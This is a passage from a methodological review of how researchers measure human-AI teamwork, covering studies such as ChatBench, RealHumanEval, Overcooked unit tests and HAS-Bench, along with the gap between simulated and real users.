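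This difference between the two versions of DALL-E 3 showed up in the outcome measure, the score, but not in the process measures of how people wrote. The preprint reports no significant difference between the two groups in average prompt length or in how closely each prompt followed the last.

In the logo task, rewriting raised DALL-E 3's advantage by 3.2%, with an interval from −5.6% to 12.1%. This result is too uncertain to support the claim in the paper's abstract that rewriting that suits the task "can modestly improve performance".

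In the first experiment, the hidden instruction only partly stopped GPT-4 from rewriting prompts. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the main DALL-E 3 group's prompts, though less heavily than the third group's. The "model effect" is therefore the effect of a whole system, including some rewriting. If GPT-4 changed DALL-E 2 users' shorter prompts more than the longer ones, the rewriting would also have affected the split between model and prompts.

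### Replaying conversations

Each DALL-E prompt made sense on its own, so the researchers could run it on either model. In a conversation, later messages depend on earlier answers. For example, "Make the second option cheaper" makes no sense if the model offered only one option. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out that conversations diverge far more than single exchanges do, which makes them hard to use in evaluation.

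Several tests of language models from 2026 replayed conversations anyway. *TurnFlow* (2026) took a simulated user's messages from a conversation with one model and sent them to another. This greatly improved or worsened the second model's results, depending on which model the messages came from. A model can thus look better or worse because its test messages were replies to a different model.

*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) used five real role-playing conversations, keeping the users' messages but preparing a well-written and a degraded version of the AI character's earlier lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models continued from the well-written version and below it when they continued from the degraded one. Five conversations are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show that a ranking can also depend on the earlier lines the models are given.

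*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reverses the method by keeping the user's messages and changing the assistant's earlier replies, to test whether a model's own words affect its final answer. According to the paper, this excludes any later adaptation by the user. None of these three tests can show how much real people gain by adapting to a language model, because each simulates the user or holds the user's messages fixed.

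The four-group design from the previous section can separate the model's effect from the user's in live conversations, because its groups correspond to the four cells of the DALL-E table. People who have just moved from A to B correspond to old prompts run on a new model, except that they can respond to what B writes. They may also begin adapting to B at once, so only their first few exchanges resemble a replay of old prompts.

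A simpler option is to replay only opening messages, which users write before seeing any answer in that conversation. The chat logs in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* would suit this, since they follow the same people from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Researchers would need the original versions of both models. This would test whether people had learned to write better opening requests, but not better follow-up questions.

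## Language-model assistants in medicine, question answering and programming

Someone who asks a chatbot for help decides what to tell it, what to ask next and whether to accept its answer, so a more capable model doesn't automatically lead to a better result. Two experiments, one with exam questions and one with programming tasks, compared people who worked with different language models. In both, the gap between the models' own scores poorly predicted the gap between their users' results. OpenAI and Meta have since replaced all the models involved, so the scores can't be used to judge today's assistants.

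### Exam questions with two chatbots

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned a standard test for language models into conversations between people and models. It used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Of these, 228 were maths questions at three levels, 84 were about physics and 84 were about moral judgements. The main study recruited 650 people online and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants saw only the name "AI Chatbot", so they did not know which model they were using.

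Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others had to try each question themselves first. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. The interface blocked copying, so people had to retype the question or put it in their own words. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every question 50 times, with no person involved.

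The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For people alone, the first figure is for the GPT-4o group and the second for the Llama group. For people with a chatbot, the first figure is for those who used it from the start and the second for those who first tried the question without it.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
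| Elementary maths | 78 / 81 | 99 | 92 / 90 | 88 | 86 / 90 |
| High school maths | 41 / 45 | 85 | 70 / 73 | 64 | 62 / 64 |
| College maths | 28 / 40 | 73 | 52 / 52 | 41 | 46 / 48 |
| Physics | 55 / 46 | 97 | 84 / 84 | 62 | 67 / 73 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 / 79 | 72 | 79 / 78 | 49 | 72 / 74 |

On average, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 percentage points. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 if they tried the question first. The published tests compare people with models, not the two groups of users with each other. The printed standard errors give 95% intervals of 3 to 14 points for the 9-point lead and 0 to 11 for the 5-point lead. Like the interval for GuessWhich, these are rough because the answers are not independent.

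The team results therefore distinguish the two models, at least for people who went straight to the chatbot. Physics is the only subject with a clear difference on its own. In college maths, the two groups differed by 12 points when they worked without help, but by only 4 to 6 points when they used different chatbots.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people worked with the models. People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone in maths, somewhat better in physics and much better on moral scenarios. But the Llama group had scored 79% on moral scenarios without any help, so there is no sign that the chatbot was useful to them there.

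A model's score when tested alone also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Many leaderboards require a single-letter answer. In that format, after five worked examples, GPT-4o got 49% of the high school maths questions right, compared with 85% when it could write out an answer. The single-letter scores differed from the users' results by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores by 10. So an unrealistic test of the model can cause part of the apparent difference between a model and its users.

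Even the free-text scores predicted poorly which questions people would get right with help, with a correlation across questions of about 0.45. Allowing for the small number of answers per question, Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with a chatbot had performed like the chatbot alone. Adding people's accuracy without the chatbot to the prediction raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63.

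### What happened in the conversations

Chang and colleagues used transcripts to find out where people and models diverged. A separate copy of GPT-4o read each conversation and recorded whether the user's first real message closely restated the question, and whether the chatbot's first and last answers were correct. Users restated the question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations, whereas benchmark testing is based on the assumption that they always do.

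The researchers then picked out the conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. They found over 300 with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama.

| What the chatbot gave the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In the first row, the user had the correct answer on the screen but submitted a different one. In the other two, the model failed in conversation on a question it could reliably answer alone. GPT-4o more often gave no clear answer, while Llama more often gave a wrong one. This difference doesn't show up in the accuracy scores, but it matters to users because a wrong answer can mislead someone who would otherwise have kept working. The two columns cover different questions, though, because Llama had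 a perfect solo score on fewer of them.

In 69% of these failed conversations with GPT-4o and 58% of those with Llama, the user's first message did not closely restate the question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out a fact needed to solve a maths problem. Chang and colleagues conclude that the change in wording largely explains the loss of accuracy. This is plausible, but the percentages alone can't establish it. If people reworded the question just as often in successful conversations, rewording would not explain why the others failed.

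Some users also submitted the correct answer to questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these cases, the chatbot had given them the answer, so the user's wording or follow-up questions may have helped. In about 10%, the chatbot began with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the correct one later. The rest include corrections by the user and lucky guesses, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

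The people who tried each question first provide a more direct measure of help and harm. With the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their correct ones. If p is the share of questions a person gets right alone, c the share of errors corrected and b the share of correct answers spoiled, the final accuracy is

Y = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

Two chatbots can produce the same Y in different ways. In an invented example, people get 60% right alone. Chatbot A corrects half of their errors and spoils none of their correct answers, so they finish with 60 + 20 = 80%. Chatbot B corrects 80% of their errors but spoils 20% of their correct answers, so they finish with 48 + 32 = 80%. The published rates combine GPT-4o and Llama. Calculating c and b separately for each model would show whether one of them misled people more often.

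Researchers could also run a replay analysis, because both groups worked on the same questions and Chang and colleagues have released the conversations. Sending Llama the opening messages written for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o those written for Llama, would show how much of the 9-point lead came from the models and how much from the way their users wrote.

### A simulated user trained on the transcripts

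Since experiments with people are expensive, Chang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to play the user, using conversations about 237 of the questions. They tested it on the remaining 159 and compared its accuracy on each question with that of real people.

Before training, the simulated user's results correlated with people's at 0.41 when it talked to GPT-4o and 0.39 when it talked to Llama. It made too few of the mistakes people make and reached a perfect score on far too many questions. Training raised the correlations to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama.

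For Llama, this is barely better than leaving out the user, because Llama's free-text score alone had a correlation of 0.61 with people's results on the same questions. For GPT-4o, that correlation was 0.49, so the trained simulator added more. Neither correlation shows whether the simulator would correctly estimate the gap between two models, which a developer choosing between them needs to know.

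### Ability alone and ability with AI

A simple average can't tell whether a group did well because its chatbot was good, its questions were easy or its members were skilled. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate these influences with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The basic version, as *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) sets it out, gives each person a skill s and each question a difficulty d:

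P(correct) = σ(s − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as skill exceeds difficulty and falls towards 0 as difficulty exceeds skill.

Riedl and Weidmann's model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. A simplified version of the idea uses two equations. Person i answers question j, either alone or with AI model m:

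Alone: P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − dⱼ)

With AI: P(correct) = σ(κᵢ + γₘ − dⱼ)

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is the person's ability with AI, and γ is the AI model's contribution. Adding 1 to everyone's κ and subtracting 1 from every γ would leave the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average κ to zero. To estimate all the terms, they need people who answer some questions alone and some with AI, and questions that many people answer both ways. Riedl and Weidmann's own model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior assumptions, and it allows a person's behaviour to change from moment to moment.

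Riedl and Weidmann applied a team measure to data from 667 people. They report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23, a significant difference. Team performance again distinguished the models, although by only 6 points.

This may not independently confirm the ChatBench result, because the two models are the same and the two analyses may share participants, since Riedl and Weidmann describe their material as human-AI benchmark data. They also report larger gains than a simple average of the ChatBench table, which gives about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 to 12 for Llama. Adjusting for ability and difficulty can change such figures considerably, because the size of a gain in percentage points depends on the person's starting score.

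Consider an AI that adds 1.5 to everyone's ability on the model's scale. On a question with d = 0, a person with an ability of −1 goes from a 27% to a 62% chance of answering correctly, a gain of 35 points. A person with an ability of 2 goes from 88% to 97%, a gain of 9. Riedl and Weidmann find that less able people gain most from AI and that AI helps most on difficult tasks. Part of that pattern would appear in percentage points even if the AI raised everyone's ability equally on the model's scale.

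### The person's part in the result

According to Riedl and Weidmann, people's ability when working with AI is distinct from their ability when working alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it did better with AI, but no better by themselves. Moment-to-moment changes in this perspective-taking also affected the quality of the AI's responses. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports preliminary results in which perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity distinguished the people who worked best with AI, while the models' benchmark scores did not.

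These differences add noise when researchers compare two AIs. If one group has more people who are good at working with AI, its model will look better. Random assignment balances the groups on average, but a small study can still have uneven groups. Testing solo ability beforehand wouldn't fully correct for this, because the test measures θ and the imbalance is in κ, the ability to work with AI.

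The word "synergy" in Riedl and Weidmann's title refers to an improvement over people working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuously updated meta-analysis, uses a stricter definition, which requires the team to beat whichever of its members does better alone. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Across the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than their better member by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o likewise did better than people alone in every subject but usually did worse than GPT-4o alone.

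A human-AI team's advantage over people working alone doesn't show how the two partners contributed either. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that such comparisons can't distinguish an AI that replaces the person's work from one that adds to it. Someone who copies every answer from a strong model will do much better than they would alone, without contributing anything.

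### Programmers with seven models

The programming experiment measured time as well as success. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. One group of 39 had no AI. The others each used one of seven models from Meta's CodeLlama family and OpenAI's GPT series, either in a chat window or as an autocomplete tool that suggested code while they typed. Each model group had roughly 25 to 35 people.

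Mozannar and colleagues withheld the task description from the models to imitate real work, where only the programmer knows the goal at the start. The chat models would still have received whatever the user told them, and the autocomplete models could read the code in the editor.

People without AI spent an average of 400 seconds on a task. People with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster (p = 0.04), those with CodeLlama-34b were 64 seconds faster (p = 0.12), and those with GPT-4o were 60 seconds faster (p = 0.10). People with the smallest model, CodeLlama-7b, were 10 seconds slower. None of the groups differed significantly in the number of tasks completed. Better models therefore tended to make people faster, but only the speedup with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant.

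The gains in speed did not follow the gains on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. The table compares the chat versions of three models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Benchmark score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b against CodeLlama-7b | 19% higher | 22.8% faster (2.8 to 38.7) |
| GPT-3.5 against CodeLlama-34b | 85% higher | 8.3% faster (−11.2 to 24.6) |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit, but the intervals are too wide to establish this. The interval for GPT-3.5's improvement over CodeLlama-34b extends to 24.6%, so that improvement could have been as large as CodeLlama-34b's over CodeLlama-7b.

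They also found no significant difference in time between people using GPT-4o and people using GPT-3.5 in the chat window. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers added the GPT-4o group later, after the model's release, and did not assign people to it at random. Without an equivalence test, the result also can't show that the two models were equally useful.

### Which coding logs reflected the difference

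The logs contained several possible process measures, which ranked the models differently. Programmers accepted 5% of the autocomplete suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, compared with 9% from CodeLlama-7b and 15% from GPT-3.5. They also rated the CodeLlama-34b models as less helpful than the CodeLlama-7b models, yet they were faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b.

Participants' comments suggest why. In 54% of the responses about CodeLlama-34b, participants with autocomplete mentioned that it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. In the chat window, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the other two. Slow or irrelevant suggestions can annoy a programmer without adding much time to the task overall, especially if the programmer dismisses them quickly.

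Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still in the editor after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the differences in speed. Programmers often accept a suggestion just so they can read it properly, then delete it, so counting acceptances as successes can include suggestions that wasted their time. Survival is a better measure of whether they used the code, though it doesn't show whether the code was correct.

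An average over all tasks also hid differences between kinds of work. People with AI were 26.3% faster on data manipulation and 17.1% faster at editing existing code, but 11.4% slower on algorithm problems. Mozannar and colleagues describe these results as suggestive. If they hold, the result of comparing two coding assistants could depend as much on the mix of tasks as on the assistants.

### Why the gap between models shrinks

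The gap between two models can shrink even if people behave in exactly the same way with both. Let a be the probability that a model answers correctly when it has all the information. Let s be the probability that the user supplies that information, and u the probability that the user adopts a correct answer. If any of these steps fails, the user falls back on their own answer, which is correct with probability p. Assuming that the steps are independent and that wrong answers from the model do no harm, the team's accuracy is

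Y = sua + (1 − sua)p

The difference between two models is then

Y₁ − Y₂ = su(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)

Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 70%. With either model, users supply the necessary information 70% of the time, adopt a correct answer 90% of the time, and would get half the questions right alone. The 25-point gap between the models then shrinks to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 25, or about 8 points, between the users' scores. These values are invented, but ordinary losses at each step can produce a reduction as large as the one in ChatBench.

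Models can differ in both s and u. A model that asks for a missing fact increases s, and one that explains its answer clearly may increase u. Either behaviour could make a model more useful than researchers would expect from its solo score. The final score combines s and u, but researchers can estimate them separately from transcripts.

The theoretical paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that a more capable AI would always help people who combined its information with their own in the best possible way. It would help less if they were experts or if it mostly repeated what they already knew. When people use the AI imperfectly, the effect of a more capable one is harder to predict.

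### Ceilings, distance and the number of observations

The factor (1 − p) in the formula describes a *ceiling effect*, in which a better assistant can help only a little because people already succeed alone. In elementary maths, people got about 80% right without AI. Those who tried the question first then reached 90% with either chatbot, although GPT-4o alone scored 11 points higher than Llama alone. A researcher using only these questions could have concluded that the models were equally useful.

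A second kind of ceiling appears when both models succeed alone. Then a₁ − a₂ is close to zero, and any difference between the teams must come from how the models communicate. Questions that are easy for the models are therefore useful for studying communication, provided people can't answer them without help.

Very hard questions provide little information about collaboration, because the team's score is close to a test of the model alone. Chang and colleagues included fewer college maths questions because early trials showed that most people couldn't do them and tended to accept the chatbot's first answer with little discussion. In ChatBench, physics separated the chatbots best because people got only about half the questions right and the models were 35 points apart.

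Differences between models are generally harder to detect when the models are similar. An early trial of ChatBench with 100 people also included GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Its users' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of GPT-4o's users, so the researchers dropped it and collected more answers for the other two models, which were further apart. This was a sensible use of their budget, but it made the main study's comparison an easy one. A company choosing between two similar assistants would need a larger study.

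The number and type of observations also affect which differences a study can detect. In ChatBench, hundreds of people each gave nine answers with a chatbot. In the programming experiment, people completed an average of 3.6 tasks, and completion times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If people's average times varied by that much, a comparison of two groups of 30 would have a 95% margin of error of about 77 seconds, almost a fifth of the time people needed without AI, so the experiment could easily miss a difference that an employer would care about.

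Neither experiment gave people long to get used to their assistant. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, call for more research on how people learn to work with AI. In the formula, learning could raise both s and u, as people find out what information to give a model and when to believe its answers. If s and u rose equally with both models, the gap between the teams would grow towards the gap between the models. If people learned more with the weaker model, because its mistakes forced them to write more carefully, the gap between the teams could shrink.

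---

I left out the medical study by Bean and colleagues. The researcher reports that the tool rejected the preprint as "not to be used" and asks you to decide whether this also applies to the journal version. I found no decision, so I used neither version. If you clear the study, it belongs at the start of this section. Until then, the section has nothing on medicine, despite its heading.

The pages contained no newer coding studies. They also lacked Riedl and Weidmann's exact formula, so the section gives a simplified one and labels it as simplified.

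## Scripted and simulated partners

People adapt to the AI they work with, which can hide a difference between two AIs, so researchers sometimes replace the person with a program. The program can be a scripted partner, like the one Biswas and colleagues used in Overcooked, or a *simulated user*, a trained model that plays the human's part and responds to what the AI does. Simulated users are now usually language models.

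A scripted partner takes the human's place and follows a fixed strategy. In the first section's invented example, A would score higher with a script that follows strategy 1, and B would score higher with one that follows strategy 2. Either result would reveal a difference between the AIs that we would miss if we only saw practised people score equally with both, but neither would show which AI is more useful to people.

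A scripted partner doesn't tire, and researchers can restart it for every game, which rules out carry-over effects. But it can't work around a fault in the agent it plays with, as people apparently did with the Overcooked agents that scored nothing when paired with the script.

A language model playing the user can compensate for some of a chatbot's mistakes, for example by rephrasing a question the chatbot misunderstood. This is more realistic than a script, but it brings back part of the original problem, because rephrasing can make a chatbot that often misunderstands look as good as one that rarely does. If researchers start a new copy of the simulated user for each task, it also can't learn the AI's habits over several sessions, as people do.

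### Unit tests for cooperative agents

Programmers check software with *unit tests*, which run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the output it should produce. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to Overcooked in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They had first tried testing agents with people, but people's play varied so much that the tests would have needed huge samples.

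Each test consists of a situation and the response that a competent partner should give. For example:

- The agent is blocking a partner who is carrying a soup to the serving counter and won't give way. The agent passes if it moves aside.
- The partner has stopped moving, as if the player had left the keyboard, and a soup is ready. The agent passes if it picks up the soup and delivers it.

In the second test, the AI has to do its partner's share of the work, which reverses the roles from the Overcooked games with people.

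The suite has ten kinds of situation. Five involve unusual states of the kitchen, such as counters full of objects, where the right response hardly depends on the partner. Three depend on what the partner is currently doing. The other two depend on what the partner has been doing for a while, so the agent should need memory to pass them. Knott and colleagues kept only situations with an obvious correct response. They varied the starting positions, ran the tests 50 times and recorded the share of successes as the pass rate.

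For comparison, they also measured each agent's average reward with 20 artificial partners. Half were imitations of human players. The other half were planners, which choose tasks and routes by hand-written rules and were given pauses and mistakes to make them more like people. The table shows the results for a program of each type.

| Program | Average reward | Kitchen states | Partner's current behaviour | Partner's past behaviour |
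|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Planner | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The rewards differ by 5.9 points, less than a third of the reward for one soup. But the planner passed almost four times as many of the kitchen-state tests.

Knott and colleagues then trained agents in several ways, and none scored above 65% on the tests. When the researchers started practice games from situations in recorded human games, most pass rates rose, but the average reward stayed the same or fell. Gessler and colleagues later used a similar method with recorded AI games. Agents that trained with a single planner earned almost the same reward as agents that trained with a single imitation, but passed more of Knott and colleagues' kitchen-state tests. On the other tests, they did the same or worse.

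Reward could also rise without a clear change in the pass rate. Agents that trained with a mixture of planners and imitations earned more reward than agents that trained with imitations alone, but their pass rates were about the same. The extra reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens. The mixture also resembled the partners that Knott and colleagues used to measure reward, which probably raised the agents' scores.

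The planner's high pass rates are less impressive because the same researchers wrote both its rules and the tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, they ran a version of the planner with its abilities set to the maximum. This version passed 75% of the tests that should need memory, although it keeps almost no record of the past, so those tests don't isolate memory well. Knott and colleagues also don't show that agents with higher pass rates do better with people.

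### Equal success in HAS-Bench

Newer tests use language models as both partners. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 397 tasks in retail, telecoms, air travel, coding, research and bargaining. A simulated user holds information, gives feedback or approves risky actions. The main measure is the share of tasks in which the team meets every requirement in a single attempt.

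One of the benchmark's process measures is the *human intervention rate*, the share of steps that the simulated user takes. Another is the *action safety rate*, the share of tasks in which a language model, acting as judge, finds no unsafe action by the agent. Cancelling a booking without permission counts against the agent even if it later restores the booking.

The action safety rate depends on how many actions an agent takes. If 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, independently of each other, its rate is about 90% on tasks with ten actions and 67% on tasks with 40. An agent that works in many small steps can therefore look less safe than one that takes fewer steps.

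The third measure, *initiative entropy*, describes how evenly the partners share the initiative. The judge labels each step as taking the initiative, such as proposing a plan, or as reacting, such as answering a question. If n participants are active and participant i takes a share pᵢ of the initiative steps, then

H = −(1 / log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With two partners and a 50/50 split, H is 1. With a 90/10 split, it is

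−(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) / log 2 ≈ 0.47

Initiative entropy is 0.47 whether the AI or the person takes 90% of the initiative, so two systems can have the same score even if one leads the user and the other waits for instructions.

In coding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced by newer models, each completed 52.2% of the 115 tasks with the simulated user, and their partial-credit scores were also the same. The task counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Wu and colleagues report.

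| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 45 | 30 |
| Failed alone, solved with the user | 24 | 40 |
| Solved alone, failed with the user | 9 | 10 |
| Solved with the user | 60 | 60 |
| Human intervention rate | 32.2% | 27.9% |

Two thirds of Claude's successes were on tasks it had failed alone, compared with two fifths of GPT-4.1's. This would matter to a company whose staff have little time to answer questions. Each model made only one attempt per task and condition, so some of the changes may be due to chance, but the two models differed widely in how much they solved alone.

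The intervention rates are weaker evidence that the models behaved differently. For GPT-4.1 in coding, Wu and colleagues report a rate of 32.2% in one comparison and 22% in another that appears to use the same setting. This unexplained difference is more than twice the gap between the models.

Process measures can miss the same changes as the success rate. In a further experiment, the simulated user volunteered information at a fixed moment instead of waiting for questions. On the 30 research tasks, GPT-4.1's successes rose from 20 to 21 and initiative entropy from 0.95 to 0.96. But a task-by-task comparison shows that half of the results changed, eight from failure to success and seven from success to failure. The judge attributed six of the seven new failures to information that came too early.

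### Teams with one or two simulated colleagues

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* varies how a team organises its work. An AI analyses archaeological data, either alone or with simulated colleagues, and submits a hypothesis. One colleague has instructions to concentrate on data analysis and the other on interpreting the question. Each type of team attempted each of the 38 tasks three times.

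To measure the process, the researchers made a *reference workflow graph* for each task. Its nodes are pieces of reasoning or evidence, and its links show which pieces depend on others. A graph can include several valid methods, so a team doesn't lose credit for choosing one over another. A language model drafted the graphs from the data, the question and the reference answer, and people checked them.

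One task is to find the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers fell together for the second time. A route might have four nodes: choose the right two columns, find every century in which both fell, put those centuries in order and pick the second. A judge gives 1 for a completed node, 0.5 for a partly completed one and 0 for a missing one. A team that completes the first two nodes, partly completes the third and misses the last would have an average *workflow coverage* of 2.5/4, or about 0.63. *Hypothesis support* separately measures how well the evidence in the log supports the team's submission.

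The researchers tried two ways of organising the teams. With *shared memory*, the team first writes down who knows what, who is responsible for what and what evidence the answer needs. With *approval gates*, a particular colleague must approve certain actions before they take effect. The table shows the results for the AI alone and for teams with both colleagues.

| Team | Performance | Initiative entropy | Messages | Workflow coverage | Hypothesis support |
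|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.71 | – | – | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| No added structure | 0.63 | 0.54 | 6.1 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Shared memory | 0.69 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Gates with preassigned approvers | 0.64 | 0.58 | 6.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Shared memory, and gates that the team assigns | 0.76 | 0.85 | 18 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Adding two colleagues without any structure lowered average performance from 0.71 to 0.63, and adding the full structure raised it to 0.76. These differences are uncertain because each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06. If the averages are treated as independent, the drop is about one standard error of the difference, and the rise is less than two. All teams worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

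Sharing the initiative more evenly is not a reliable sign of better work. Initiative entropy rises with performance in this table, but not when the AI has only one colleague. When that colleague interpreted the question, shared memory raised entropy from 0.37 to 0.69, while performance fell from 0.68 to 0.64. When the colleague was the data analyst, preassigned approvers lowered entropy from 0.31 to 0.25, while performance rose from 0.69 to 0.74.

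Workflow coverage stayed between 0.61 and 0.65 in every type of team, so it couldn't distinguish the ways of working that the researchers had deliberately made different. The AI alone had the highest hypothesis support but not the highest performance. The errors are again large, but these averages don't show that either measure predicts which teams do best.

The best teams also sent three times as many messages as teams without added structure. Extra messages take a simulated colleague no effort, but a person would have to read and answer them. The AI and both colleagues ran on the same language model, so their different instructions didn't give them the different knowledge real specialists would have.

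### Simulated users compared with real ones

The choice of simulated user can affect the success rate more than the choice of AI agent. On a sample of 60 HAS-Bench tasks, GPT-4.1 as the agent succeeded 26.7% of the time when GPT-4.1 also played the user, and 40.0% when DeepSeek-V3 did. When GPT-4.1 played the user for both agents, the GPT-4.1 agent led Claude Sonnet 4 by 5 points.

The simulated user's personality also affects success. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated user three personalities for each kind of task, such as a novice, a senior reviewer and an impatient programmer for coding. Success varied between personalities by 21.8 percentage points in coding and 63 points in bargaining. The human intervention rate varied by no more than 4 points for any kind of task.

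In this sample, neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude did best with a copy of itself, the pairing used in self-play. GPT-4.1 did worse with its copy than with any of the three other simulated users, and Claude succeeded on 11.7% of tasks with its copy and 21.7% with GPT-4.1. Wu and colleagues call their default user conservative because it produced the smallest gain for GPT-4.1, but they compared it only with other simulated users. Their human reviewers checked whether the scenarios were realistic but did not check whether the simulated users behaved like people.

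A direct check of simulated users requires real people to work with the same AI on the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this with τ-bench, a test in which an AI handles customers' requests, such as changing a booking. The AI and the scoring stay the same whether the customer is real or simulated. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites *Lost in Simulation* for differences between agents' success rates with simulated and real users.

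Results with simulated and real partners can differ greatly. The Overcooked agent HSP earned almost four times as many points with a model of human play as with people. But this doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison between systems. Suppose people succeed 60% of the time with system A and 55% with system B. If simulated users succeed 75% and 70% of the time, both rates are too high but the difference is right. If they succeed 70% and 75% of the time, the ranking is wrong. Researchers therefore need real and simulated results for at least two systems, preferably ones as similar to each other as the systems they want to compare.

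A matching success rate is not enough either. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should also reproduce which interactions fail and how. In its data from τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test, real users succeeded 61% of the time. If simulated users also succeeded on 61 of 100 tasks, but only 15 of their 39 failures were on tasks where real users failed, the overlap would be about what chance would produce. A developer who used that simulator to decide which tasks to improve would do no better than picking tasks at random.

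A simulated user can also look convincing without producing the results a real user would. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding assistants, four people compared pairs of work sessions and guessed which one had a real user. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%). The paper concludes that people generally can't tell simulated users from real ones. But this comparison only tests whether the sessions look alike. A simulated programmer who describes every bug a little more clearly than real programmers do could look genuine and still raise every assistant's score.

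### Which process measures are worth having

A process measure should give similar results when researchers repeat it under the same conditions, which is a concern when a language model does the labelling. Wu and colleagues set out a plan for people to check 600 of the labelling model's decisions, including 120 initiative labels, but the agreement figures they report are for scenario quality.

The measure should also distinguish systems that are known to differ. The five agents in Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game are useful for checking this, because the researchers knew exactly which rule they had changed. The count of steals distinguished agents that differed in one of those rules. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* similarly tests the criteria for scoring simulators.

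Finally, the measure should predict something people care about, such as how well a new user will do or how tiring the work will be. To test this, researchers could measure a set of AIs with scripted partners, then have new people work with each AI and report their effort. They would need many AIs because a correlation across only a few can depend heavily on one unusual agent, as it did in the Hanabi study with eight agents.

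Timing measures, which researchers in human-robot interaction call *fluency* measures, are good candidates for such a test. Researchers can use a timestamped log to calculate how long each partner waits, how long both work at once, and how much time passes between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next. For example, two teams could get the same score by completing five orders in ten minutes, even though one AI makes the person wait for one minute and the other for four.

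Waiting time alone doesn't show why the person in the first team waited less. The AI may have been prompt, or the person may have been doing most of the work. A count of the tasks each of them did would distinguish these explanations.

### One measure or many

Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) argue in *Alignment-Process-Outcome* that no single measure can represent the quality of collaboration. Outcomes alone don't show how a team explored the options or whose wishes affected its decisions. If only agreement is measured, a team that settled too quickly on a mediocre solution can look good, and if only efficiency is measured, useful backtracking can look like failure. Li and colleagues want researchers to report the quality of the result, the efficiency of the work and the path the team took, including where it branched or turned back.

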